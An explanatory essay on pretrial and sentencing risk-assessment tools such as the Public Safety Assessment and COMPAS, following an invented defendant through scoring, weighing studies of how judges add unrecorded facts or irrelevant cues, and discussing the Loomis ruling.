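# Human-in-the-Loop Court Algorithms and the Case Facts Judges Add

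## How a risk score reaches a judge

A decision-support algorithm in a court is a formula or model that gives the judge a score, a recommendation or a summary and leaves the decision to the judge. This arrangement is called "human in the loop" because a person makes or can change every decision. The most studied type is the criminal risk score, a number or category for the estimated chance of a later event, such as a new arrest. Judges see risk scores at bail and sentencing, and parole boards use them too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) acknowledge in their review of the field, *Man and Machine*, that almost all the research comes from the United States. Its findings may not hold under other legal systems.

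Bail is the decision whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. American jails take in more than 10 million people a year, and most see a judge within 24 to 36 hours. At that hearing, the arraignment, the defendant hears the charges and may enter a plea. Some courts decide on release then, others at a later appearance. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that the judge usually has a few minutes per case. Judges consider much the same factors (missed court dates, past convictions, the danger to others, sometimes drug use or homelessness) but weigh them differently, so two people with similar records can get different terms in the same courthouse. Courts adopted scoring tools largely to reduce that variation and to hold fewer people in jail.

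The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the example used here, scores a defendant from age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development, which drew on about 750,000 cases. In July 2026, *Implementing the PSA*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which helps courts adopt the tool, listed four statewide users (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and more than a hundred counties and cities. Three of those counties, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, joined in 2026. Other courts use a tool from Virginia or one from Ohio, and the federal courts have their own. In a 2019 survey, about two thirds of the responding counties reported using some pretrial tool.

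### Nine facts, three scores

Ellis, an invented defendant, is 21. Police in Portland, Oregon, arrest him one night for stealing a bicycle. He already has an open shoplifting case and one earlier misdemeanour conviction. Eight months ago he missed a hearing, and the court issued a warrant.

Portland is in Multnomah County, where *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) tested the PSA on 7,077 closed cases. County staff stationed in the jail look up Ellis's record in local and state databases and fill in the nine items without interviewing him. Until June 2023, the county used a version of the Virginia tool that required staff to ask each defendant three questions, and they could not complete enough interviews to give judges a score for everyone. Switching to the PSA let the county screen every adult booked into the jail, but it also removed the three questions, which were the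 only part of the assessment that defendants answered themselves.

Software then calculates the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand. The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full points table, which has a column for each of three outcomes: failing to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Ellis's points add up as follows.

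| Recorded fact | Ellis | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent offence and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
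| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Reported as** | | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No flag** |

The table has eleven rows of facts because two of the nine items have a second part. The last step converts points to a scale and combines totals that the designers found had similar outcomes. For example, a total of either three or four points for missing court becomes a 4 on the scale. For violence, the tool reports only a yes or no, and four or more points produce a yes.

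Even at this stage, the results depend on local choices, because each jurisdiction writes its own list of violent offences. The list affects the violence flag and, through prior convictions, the new-arrest score. In Multnomah County, a group of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives wrote the list, which includes first-degree burglary and hazing.

In Multnomah County, 35.3% of released defendants who scored 4 for missing court missed at least one hearing and had a warrant issued. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 63.3% of defendants who scored 4 made their court dates, so 36.7% did not. Among defendants who scored 5 for a new arrest, as Ellis did, 30.1% were rearrested in Multnomah County and 34% in New Mexico. These rates describe groups, and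 Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool does not give an actual probability for a single person. The groups also include only people whom a judge had already released, often under supervision.

### From prediction to recommendation

The tool's scores are predictions. Staff turn them into a recommendation using a separate local grid, with the missing-court score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. Each cell holds a level of supervision. In Multnomah County, Level 0 means release on recognizance (a promise to return) with no reporting. Level 1 requires a phone call once a month, Level 2 every other week, and Level 3 every week. The top level, 3+, can add a monthly visit in person. Suppose the grid puts Ellis's scores at Level 3. The staff then recommend that level in their report.

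The PSA uses the same formula everywhere, but the grid is set locally, so identical scores can lead to different conditions in different places, as Severson and colleagues point out. San Francisco's framework, for instance, raises the supervision level for certain charges regardless of the score. No amount of data would remove these differences, because the lines on the grid reflect how a community ranks two kinds of mistake.

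Let *p* be the chance that Ellis misses court if nobody supervises him. Let *a* be the harm of burdening a person who would have come anyway, and *b* the harm of a missed hearing that supervision would have prevented. Supervising him is worthwhile on average when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). That threshold is 50% for a county that considers the two mistakes equally bad, and 25% for one that considers a missed hearing three times as bad as an unnecessary burden. If both counties predict that *p* is about 36%, Ellis goes home without conditions in the first and reports to an officer in the second. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as a value judgment that evidence cannot settle.

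The algebra also rests on an unstated assumption that supervision works. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes risk scores on this point. It sorts defendants into four groups by what would happen if they were released without cash bail and what would happen if they were released only on payment. Some would stay out of trouble either way. Others would be rearrested either way, so bail achieves nothing for them. A third group would offend only without bail, and a fourth only with it, because the bail itself does harm. A risk score estimates what happens without bail, so it gives the same high number to people whom bail would stop and people whom it would not, although there is a case for imposing bail only on the people it would stop. A high score is a reason to look for something that helps, but it doesn't show whether bail, a phone call or a text reminder would help.

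The kinds of recommendation the grid can make have changed over time. The PSA's original Decision Making Framework turned scores and charges into a recommended pretrial decision. *Responsible Use of the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, reports that Arnold Ventures replaced it in 2018 with a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions for people whom the court releases. The organisation's guide *Promoting Success* says the matrix should never include detention. Courts still differ in practice. The Utah courts that Imai and colleagues studied used a framework that covered release, bail and monitoring, whereas judges in Multnomah County do not use the scores to decide on detention. A judge who "departs from the recommendation" may therefore be jailing someone the tool would free, or may only be asking for a call every week instead of every two weeks. Figures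 for how often judges depart from recommendations should be read with this difference in mind.

### What the judge sees and may order

By the time Ellis's case comes up, the judge has a short report on paper or on screen. The Utah version gives the scores, the values of the nine inputs, the past events that produced those values, and the recommendation. The list of past events lets a judge or defence lawyer spot a conviction that belongs to someone else. The PSA's rules require each report to show all nine answers and the three scores, and forbid combining the scores into one. Multnomah County departs from these rules by computing the violence flag but leaving it out of the report, because its court partners feared that the flag would mislead judges.

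The judge can then release Ellis on recognizance or attach conditions such as regular reporting, drug tests or an electronic tag. Many courts can also set cash bail, which keeps him in jail until somebody pays. In some cases the judge can remand him, which keeps him in jail without the option of bail. State law and local court rules determine who is eligible for detention. Under guidance from California Courts (2024) for a court that uses the Ohio tool, the judge considers that question first and uses the grid only after deciding against detention. In New Orleans, Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) tells judges that the local matrix is an additional tool and that they will continue to base decisions on the circumstances behind the arrest.

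How much a judge can learn about those circumstances depends on the procedure. At an arraignment in open court, the defence lawyer can speak for Ellis, and his mother may be in the gallery. In the four Utah counties where Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the PSA, the judge made the first decision without a hearing or any statement from either side. The judge logged in to an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn narrative from the arresting officer, and the results of a criminal-history search, if the judge chose to run one.

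### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually evaluate these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. If one released defendant who missed court and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the one who missed court, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 ranks about 65 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

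Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, from the literature up to the end of 2018. The AUC values ran from 0.64 to 0.73, in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary. Newer figures for the PSA fall in or near that range, except for violence:

| Outcome | Multnomah County (Lovins and Magnuson) | New Mexico (Severson and colleagues) |
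|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 0.633 | 0.713 |
| New arrest | 0.658 | 0.678 |
| New violent arrest (flag) | 0.524 | 0.584 |

Researchers rate these numbers differently. Lovins and Magnuson call 0.633 "acceptable", but 0.63 is poor on the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues use. The tool's performance also varies by place. Its AUC for predicting missed court dates fell to 0.587 among felony defendants in Multnomah County, yet the New Mexico sample, which was all felony cases, produced the best figure in the table. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected cases differently, and New Mexico's covers only two judicial districts because jail records elsewhere were too unreliable. Still, it suggests that a court should test the tool on its own defendants before trusting a published average.

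In Multnomah County, 10.1% of defendants with the violence flag were later arrested for a violent offence, against 5.8% of the others. The flagged group was riskier, but nine in ten of its members were not arrested for violence, so the flag can be of little use for assessing one person. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants commit a new offence, a tool that predicts "no offence" for everybody will be right more than 95% of the time without giving the judge any useful information. The AUC avoids this problem, but it measures only ranking, and a tool could rank people well and still put every probability too high. Calibration, which compares predicted with actual rates, would reveal this error, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report it.

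In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a former supporter of such tools, called for their abolition and described their results as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin replied that the tools should be compared with judges working without them. Both sides have a point on the AUC figures alone. A tool that ranks two pairs in three correctly provides weak support for a claim about Ellis, but it is quite useful for sorting thousands of people into those who need a reminder and those who need more. The figures cannot show whether a judge would have ranked the same pairs better.

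Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most tools in use are actuarial point systems, an older statistical approach that involves little artificial intelligence in the current sense. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The only exception the reviewers found in practice in criminal risk assessment was Pennsylvania's parole board, which has used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Other agencies may have avoided machine learning because it is hard to see how it reaches its results. They may also have little to gain from it, because it works best with complex data such as text or images, and a risk tool typically uses only a handful of facts. In simulations, machine learning has outperformed the older methods only some of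 the time.

### Two predictions about one defendant

That handful of facts is where the judge and the tool part company. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the difference with a small model. Call the recorded information *X*: for Ellis, his age, the open case, the conviction and the missed hearing. Call the unrecorded information *U*: facts that the judge has and the tool's data lack. There is also a third ingredient, ε (epsilon), for cues that catch the judge's attention but say little or nothing about the outcome, and for plain fatigue. The two predictions are then

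tool's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, ε)

where *f* and *g* are the ways in which each turns information into a forecast.

Suppose Ellis missed his hearing eight months ago because he was in hospital, and his lawyer has the discharge letter. The database records the warrant but not why he missed the hearing. Without that entry, his points for missing court would fall from four to two and his points for a new arrest from seven to six. Each score would drop by one step, to 3 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest. The letter belongs to *U*, and a judge who reads it has good grounds to think the printed scores are too high. Suppose also that Ellis slouches and mumbles, and that his case is the fortieth that day. These facts belong to ε, and they may push the judge the other way.

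A judge can't easily separate the two kinds of cue. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list expressions of remorse under *U* and demeanour under ε, but a judge infers remorse largely from demeanour. The tool's function *f* always treats defendants with Ellis's record identically, whereas *g* varies from judge to judge even when *X* is the same. A judge can therefore know more than the tool and still predict worse, if the noise and inconsistency reduce accuracy more than the extra facts improve it.

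The judge's final order is also more than a prediction, because judges may weigh deterrence or retribution, which are not part of *f*. If Ellis's judge ignores Level 3 and releases him on his promise to return, the court file will show a departure from the recommendation. It may not show whether the judge departed because of the hospital letter, a different view of the value of supervision, or something about that afternoon.

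## What judges know that the algorithm does not

The American psychologist Paul Meehl firmly believed in formulas, but even he would have wanted the judge to read Ellis's hospital letter. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules and found that the experts seldom did better. But he allowed an exception, which has become the classic statement of when a person should depart from a formula. In the version he published in 1957, a sociologist's equation puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and nobody sensible would stick with 90%. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the several hundred cases the sociologist used to build and check it.

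Meehl also explained why the broken-leg case is so easy. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken. The injury keeps nearly everybody at home, whatever else is true of them, and understanding why requires no disputed theory. Ellis's letter meets only part of that standard. A clerk can phone the hospital to confirm it, but it only removes one reason to think Ellis will miss his next court date. His open case and earlier conviction still count. Much of what a judge hears is weaker evidence than the letter, and experts tend to overrate it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many.

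### Kinds of unrecorded information

Some unrecorded facts show that the tool's inputs are wrong. Ellis's open shoplifting case adds points to all three of his scores. If the prosecutor dropped that case last week and nobody updated the database, his lawyer can tell the judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bail magistrates in Texas, remarks that such errors ought to be rare but are not. The remedy is to fix the entry and recalculate the scores, which the tool's designers can make easy or hard.

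Other facts are missing because the events took place outside the area covered by the search. The staff who score Ellis search local and Oregon databases, but Washington State is just across the river from Portland. If he has a conviction there that the search didn't find, the prosecutor may still know about it. The formula already counts convictions, so the judge doesn't have to guess how much weight to give this one.

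The only thing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) records about what happened in the current case is whether the charge is on the local list of violent offences. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) describes what else a bail judge has, which is the narrative in the police report and whatever people say in court. Police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and sometimes relatives may speak, although the defendant usually says little. The judge might learn from these sources that the defendant took an unlocked bicycle from a rack, or that he threatened the owner when she caught him, though the charge could be theft in both cases.

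Judges may also hear about a defendant's circumstances and explanations. A defendant may have a job, a new address or a mother who promises to drive him to court. Whether a court records such facts is partly its own choice. After Multnomah County stopped interviewing defendants for its risk tool, a judge would learn the answers it had used as inputs only if somebody mentioned them. Some facts, such as a job shown on a payslip, are also easier to verify than a promise.

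Judges also hear facts that matter for reasons other than risk. Texas law requires magistrates to consider whether a defendant can afford bail, which affects both whether the amount is fair and whether it will work. A sentencing judge weighs what the offender deserves. Because of these aims, a judge may count a recorded fact in a defendant's favor when the algorithm counts it against them. Being 21 adds two points to Ellis's new-arrest score, yet a judge may treat youth as a reason for mercy. A pending charge also adds points, but Manchanda and colleagues found that Texas magistrates sometimes released people despite a pending felony charge, reasoning that the existing case would ensure punishment if they offended again. Some magistrates also seemed to release people whom the immigration authorities wanted held, because they expected those authorities to take over. This resembles Meehl's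 broken leg, since a person in another agency's custody is unlikely to flee.

Stevenson and Doleac studied when judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, employment and marital status were associated with more lenient departures, but Black offenders received longer sentences. Judges may have had good reasons for some of this leniency. The racial difference suggests that they can also depart from a tool because of things that should not count, such as a defendant's appearance.

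### Bail magistrates in Harris County

Manchanda and colleagues asked whether magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston, already behave like simple formulas. They had no risk score to compare with the magistrates' choices, so they built models of the magistrates themselves. This method also identifies the decisions that recorded facts do not explain.

Since a 2019 settlement of a federal civil-rights lawsuit, the county has released most people arrested for misdemeanours promptly and without a hearing. Six groups still go before a magistrate, including people accused of domestic violence, repeat drunk driving or a new offence while on pretrial release. The magistrate hears from the prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond, which is the local form of release on recognizance, and a secured bond, which is cash bail.

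The sample contained 22,361 of these cases, which 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and early January 2025. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of them. The researchers left out cases in which pretrial staff recommended release and the magistrate agreed on paper, so the sample overrepresents contested decisions.

Manchanda and colleagues fitted decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts, such as whether the defendant is over 24 or has more than one earlier warrant, and each path through the questions ends in a predicted decision. Quite different trees can fit the same magistrate about equally well, so the researchers collected every tree with at most five levels of questions that came within 1% of the best one, on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity. Statisticians call this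 a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. One magistrate's set had only 7 trees, and several others had more than a thousand.

A decision counted as unexplained if every tree in the magistrate's set failed to predict it, that is, if *T*(*x*) ≠ *d* for every tree *T* in the set *R*, where *x* is the recorded facts and *d* is the magistrate's decision. About 18% of decisions, or roughly 4,000 cases, met this test. The share ranged from 2% for one magistrate to 33% for another. Removing these cases left the balance of grants and refusals about the same, so most of the unexplained decisions were probably refusals. In those cases, the trees predicted release but the magistrate required money.

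The researchers then read the hearing forms, including the magistrates' notes, for 100 of the unexplained decisions and traced each decision to one of three causes.

Some were mistakes on the form. In one case the data showed a personal bond, but the magistrate had argued against granting it in the comments. Somebody had ticked more than one type of bond, which cannot be right for a single hearing.

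Others depended on events outside the county, which the researchers' data did not cover. One defendant who had missed court told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. He also knew his next court date and said he would be there. The magistrate granted a personal bond. This case is very similar to that of Ellis's hospital letter, except that the note records only what the defendant said, with no sign that anyone checked it.

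The remaining cases depended on details that the charge code does not record. Manchanda and colleagues compare two men charged with assaulting a family member, at the same grade of misdemeanour, whose cases look much alike in the data. One had threatened a woman during an argument about seeing a baby, then slammed a car door on her ankle, leaving swelling and a mark. He got a personal bond with conditions. The other man, who did not get a personal bond, had punched his wife repeatedly, dragged her so that she hit her head, and struck their three-month-old child.

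### What the 18% can and cannot show

The share of decisions in which unrecorded facts mattered could be higher or lower than 18%. Some cases may be unexplained only because someone ticked the wrong box when recording the decision. The figure also depends on the method. Trees with more levels might have explained some of the leftover cases from recorded facts alone. A large set of trees has more chances to get a case right than a set of seven, so the gap between 2% and 33% may partly reflect the number of trees. The 18% could also be too low, because unrecorded facts often point the same way as recorded ones. If a magistrate refuses bond because of a savage beating, but the trees would have predicted a refusal anyway, the case counts as explained.

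Manchanda and colleagues report no similar hand check of forms from explained cases. Those forms would probably also contain details missing from the database, so finding such a detail doesn't show that it decided the case. The researchers also don't say how many of the 100 cases fell under each cause, and the causes overlap. The form they use to illustrate a missing out-of-county charge also describes an attack on a blind cousin and a threat to kill a police officer. Any of the three could have influenced the magistrate's decision. Likewise, the magistrate in the worse of the two family assaults noted that the defendant was not indigent, so the severity of the attack may not be the only reason the magistrate demanded money.

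All of this relies on magistrates reporting their reasons accurately. They must give reasons, in writing or aloud, only when they impose a secured bond, so the forms may contain less about why they let people go. Judges also have a long record of naming more factors than they use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh criminal history, employment and local ties when setting bail but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, and Dhami later found a similar pattern in two British courts. Outside bail, American federal judges have listed up to thirteen factors in trademark cases while apparently using two. A magistrate who writes down a striking detail may therefore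 be justifying a decision that rests on something simpler.

The study's more optimistic result is that, for 17 of the 21 magistrates, a single small tree matched at least 85% of decisions. But Manchanda and colleagues fitted these trees after removing the unexplained cases, which they treated as noise. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining 82%, and misses nearly all the cases they removed, it matches only about 70% of the magistrate's full caseload. Before the removal, the best trees had matched between about 60% and 99% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. A rule that refused everybody would match 82.5% of the whole sample, although it would get every grant wrong. Removing the unexplained cases makes sense for describing a magistrate's usual habits, but less sense for judging how well a formula could replace the magistrate, because those are the cases in which the magistrate may have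 known something the formula did not.

The researchers also tested consistency by matching cases that looked alike on paper. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates. The models built for Magistrates 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, so a defendant of Ellis's age might go home or stay in jail depending on which magistrate was on duty.

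The 50% coin-toss rate that Manchanda and colleagues use as a benchmark for agreement is probably too low. If magistrates refuse 82.5% of the time, two decisions drawn at random will match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). By that standard, 76% agreement is unimpressive, and 55% is so low that it is hard to interpret. Some of this may be because refusal rates vary between magistrates and the average gives every pair equal weight. The magistrates also saw somewhat different cases. The mix differed on immigration holds, poverty and certain offences, and a model predicting the magistrate from the case facts scored 12.7%, compared with 4.8% by chance.

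Unrecorded facts further complicate the comparison, because two cases that match in the database can be as different as the two family assaults. Such differences would lower agreement within each magistrate's own cases as well as between magistrates, so they can't easily explain why agreement between magistrates is so much lower. Some of the gap probably comes from the magistrates themselves, who may weigh the same fact differently or notice different things.

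The study's largest gap is that it had no data on whether defendants returned to court or offended again. Its models predict only what magistrates decide. The man who hit his wife and child may have been more dangerous than his record suggested, and most people would want a magistrate to know what he did. But the study cannot show that refusing him a personal bond prevented anything, or that magistrates who used such details made better decisions than those who ignored them. Angelova and colleagues had outcome data for the defendants of 62 bail judges and found that only some of the judges used the extra facts well.

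### Faces and other irrelevant cues

A hearing form can reveal only the influences that a magistrate is aware of and willing to write down. Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for an influence that nobody would write down. They collected arrest records and police photographs from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for the three years to January 2020. They trained one model to predict from the photograph alone whether a judge would jail the defendant, and another to predict it from the charge, criminal record, age and gender. They tested both on 9,604 cases not used in training, in which judges had jailed 23.3% of defendants.

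The two models together had an AUC of 0.780, and the photograph alone reached 0.625. Guessing would score 0.5, so the photograph achieved 0.125 of the 0.280 improvement over guessing, or about 45%. Measured by variation explained, its share was about 27%. Both percentages are shares of what the models could predict, and even together the models explained only about 11% of the variation in judges' decisions.

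The defendant's face still made a large difference to who went to jail. In each row of the table, judges detained the first group more often.

| Defendants compared | Gap in detention rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarter on the photograph model | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most "heavy-faced" quarter | 7.0 |
| Least and most "well-groomed" quarter | 5.5 |
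| Arrested for violent and for non-violent offences | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarter of skin tone | 4.3 |

The largest gap partly reflects gender, which is visible in a photograph. But gender, age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom judges would jail together explained only about 22% of the variation in the model's predictions. To find out what else mattered, the researchers generated pairs of artificial faces that differed as little as possible except in the predicted chance of detention. Volunteers learned to pick the face with the higher prediction almost 70% of the time and then described the difference. The two labels in the table, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", come from their descriptions. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

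Among released defendants, people with the kind of face that judges tended to jail were rearrested more often. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether this link was strong enough to justify the judges' behaviour as a matter of prediction. They first measured how strongly judges responded to predicted rearrest risk. Given that response, a one-unit rise in the photograph score would have to go with a rise of 1.141 in rearrest risk if judges used the face only to predict rearrest. The rise among released defendants was 0.613, about half as much.

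Nobody knows the figure for jailed defendants, and it could be higher if judges used other information to decide whom to jail. But to make up the difference, it would have to be 2.88, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. Rearrest risk would then differ by 59 percentage points between the highest and lowest quarters on the photograph model, compared with only 7.8 points between people arrested for felonies and those arrested for lesser offences. The researchers tentatively conclude that the face mostly leads judges into error. Their caution is justified because rearrest depends on the police, who may react to faces too.

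The study also does not prove that grooming or face shape causes detention. A dishevelled defendant may be drunk, ill or homeless, and the judge may have heard about that in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no sign that the two features were merely proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In an experiment, they asked volunteers to play the judge and randomly altered the defendants' photographs. The volunteers were more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions, even though the records gave no reason to. This is good evidence that the features affect volunteers' decisions, but judges' training and experience might protect them from the same effect.

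Factors other than the defendant's face may also influence judges. Earlier studies that the two economists cite have linked judges' decisions to the defendant's race, the weather, the cases just before, a hearing on the defendant's birthday and a loss by the judge's favourite football team. None of these would appear among the reasons on a Harris County form, and a judge might sincerely deny that any of them mattered.

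Courts cannot easily keep the useful facts and screen out the rest, because both often arrive together. The Utah judges who made their first decisions from paperwork could not see whether a defendant slouched or looked unkempt, but they also had no lawyer in the room to hand them a hospital letter.

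## Why courts leave the decision with the judge

A county could keep slouching, grooming and late-afternoon fatigue from affecting its supervision decisions by making the grid's recommendation binding. Ellis would get Level 3, as would everyone else whose scores fell in the same cell. None of the American courts described so far has done this. The obvious reason is that judges have information the tool lacks. A better tool could weaken that argument, but other arguments for keeping a judge have little to do with prediction.

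### Extra facts and wrong entries

In theory, more information cannot make a decision worse. A judge who reads Ellis's hospital letter can ignore it and follow the score, so the best decision with the letter is at least as good as the best one without it. Real judges can fall short of that best decision because they also believe letters and stories they should not.

The county with the 25% threshold counts an unnecessary burden as 1 unit of harm and a preventable missed hearing as 3. Suppose that, among defendants with Ellis's scores, those with a sound excuse for their earlier absence miss court 15% of the time and those with a hollow excuse miss it 38% of the time. When the judge spares someone with a sound excuse from supervision, the county avoids an average of 0.85 units of unnecessary burden and incurs 0.45 units from missed hearings, a net gain of 0.40. When the excuse is hollow, it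 avoids 0.62 units and incurs 1.14, a net loss of 0.52. Sparing defendants because of their excuses therefore reduces total harm only if the judge accepts fewer than about three hollow excuses for every four sound ones.

The numbers are invented, but they show that this argument depends on how well judges sort good stories from bad, which researchers can test. It also depends on what information the tool lacks. Manchanda and colleagues cite Fagan and Levmore's view that algorithms do better where prediction is straightforward, and people do better where the data omit something important.

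A judge can catch errors, which is a more modest task than forecasting. Manchanda and colleagues don't propose replacing judges. They argue that a person must always be available to provide recourse, meaning a way to get a wrong result changed, when the algorithm is wrong, the circumstances are unusual, or the rule is sound but somebody entered the wrong data. Even if a database is right about 99 people in 100, the hundredth may spend a week in jail because of a case that the prosecutor has already dropped.

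American courts have long recognised a version of this right. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a ruling on risk scores at sentencing, discusses *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 death-penalty case in which the trial judge relied partly on a report containing information the lawyers never saw. Justices of the United States Supreme Court found this unconstitutional because the defendant had no chance "to deny or explain" the information. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to ordinary sentencing reports, observing that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, explain or add to them.

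Recourse requires someone who can change the result before the harm is done, but that person doesn't need discretion over everything else. A court could let the judge correct Ellis's entries and recalculate his scores, then require the judge to follow the new recommendation. That would deal with the dropped shoplifting case, but it wouldn't help with the hospital letter unless the rules also listed which excuses cancel a missed hearing. The argument for wider discretion has to rest on facts that nobody could list in advance, or on reasons other than accuracy.

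### More than a forecast

One such reason is that the law has several aims and a risk score serves only one. The Wisconsin justices noted that probation and parole departments were the first to use these tools, and used them to plan supervision and treatment. Using them in sentencing is harder because sentencing has many purposes, and only some concern reoffending. Even a perfect forecast that Ellis will steal another bicycle would not show how much punishment he deserves for stealing the first. Bail has narrower aims, but they still include fairness to poor defendants.

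This is a strong objection to letting a risk score decide a sentence, but a weaker one to formulas in general, because a legislature could write several aims into a single rule. The federal sentencing guidelines do something like this with a grid based on the seriousness of the offence and the criminal record, though the United States Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Anyone who wants a judge to balance the aims case by case must also explain why a legislature should not settle the balance once for everyone. The usual answer is that the right balance depends on the details of each case, as with the two Harris County men whose assaults looked alike in the data.

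Another argument concerns what a court owes anyone whose liberty it may take away. On this view, Ellis is entitled to speak to someone who could change their mind, hear the reasons for the decision, and challenge them before a higher court. He is also entitled to a decision from an official the public appointed or elected and can hold responsible. A formula cannot consider an argument that its own rules are unjust. Wisconsin law already treats it as an error for a judge to impose a sentence without explaining the reasoning, and *Loomis* restates that rule.

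A judge in the loop doesn't guarantee any of this. The Utah judges who worked from an online file heard from nobody, and magistrates in Harris County can grant release without giving reasons. The Public Safety Assessment's points table is public, so in one respect its results are easier to explain than a judge's hunch. The argument supports leaving the decision with a judge who holds a hearing and gives honest reasons, but not with one who only signs the order.

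If Ellis's county bought a tool that drew on hospital records, payslips and every court database in the country, and it predicted missed hearings far better than any judge, the argument that judges add facts the tool lacks would be much weaker. There would also be less need for recourse, and an official who only corrected entries might be able to meet it. But the tool still wouldn't assess what Ellis deserves, and he would still have a claim to a hearing, reasons and a responsible decision-maker.

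Evidence that judges predict badly cannot refute these last claims, because they do not depend on accuracy. But it can show how much harm results from giving judges the final word. If 200 more people a year waited in jail who would have come to court anyway, the county would have to decide whether the hearings were worth it. Someone who values hearings only because they lead to better decisions should say no, but someone who thinks every defendant is owed a hearing may accept the extra detentions or look for a less harmful arrangement, such as a hearing at which the judge decides everything except the forecast.

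### The *Loomis* case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three other charges on the condition that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

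The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted statewide in 2012. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences came to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

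Loomis argued on three grounds that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. The developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check that the score was accurate. The score described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. The tool also took his gender into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

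The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent. The justices answered the objection about secrecy by noting that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including twelve earlier arrests. He could check them and argue that other facts made the scores wrong, but he could not see how Northpointe weighted the answers. The justices accepted that basing a sentence on a score alone would raise a constitutional problem, but the trial judge had other reasons and had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

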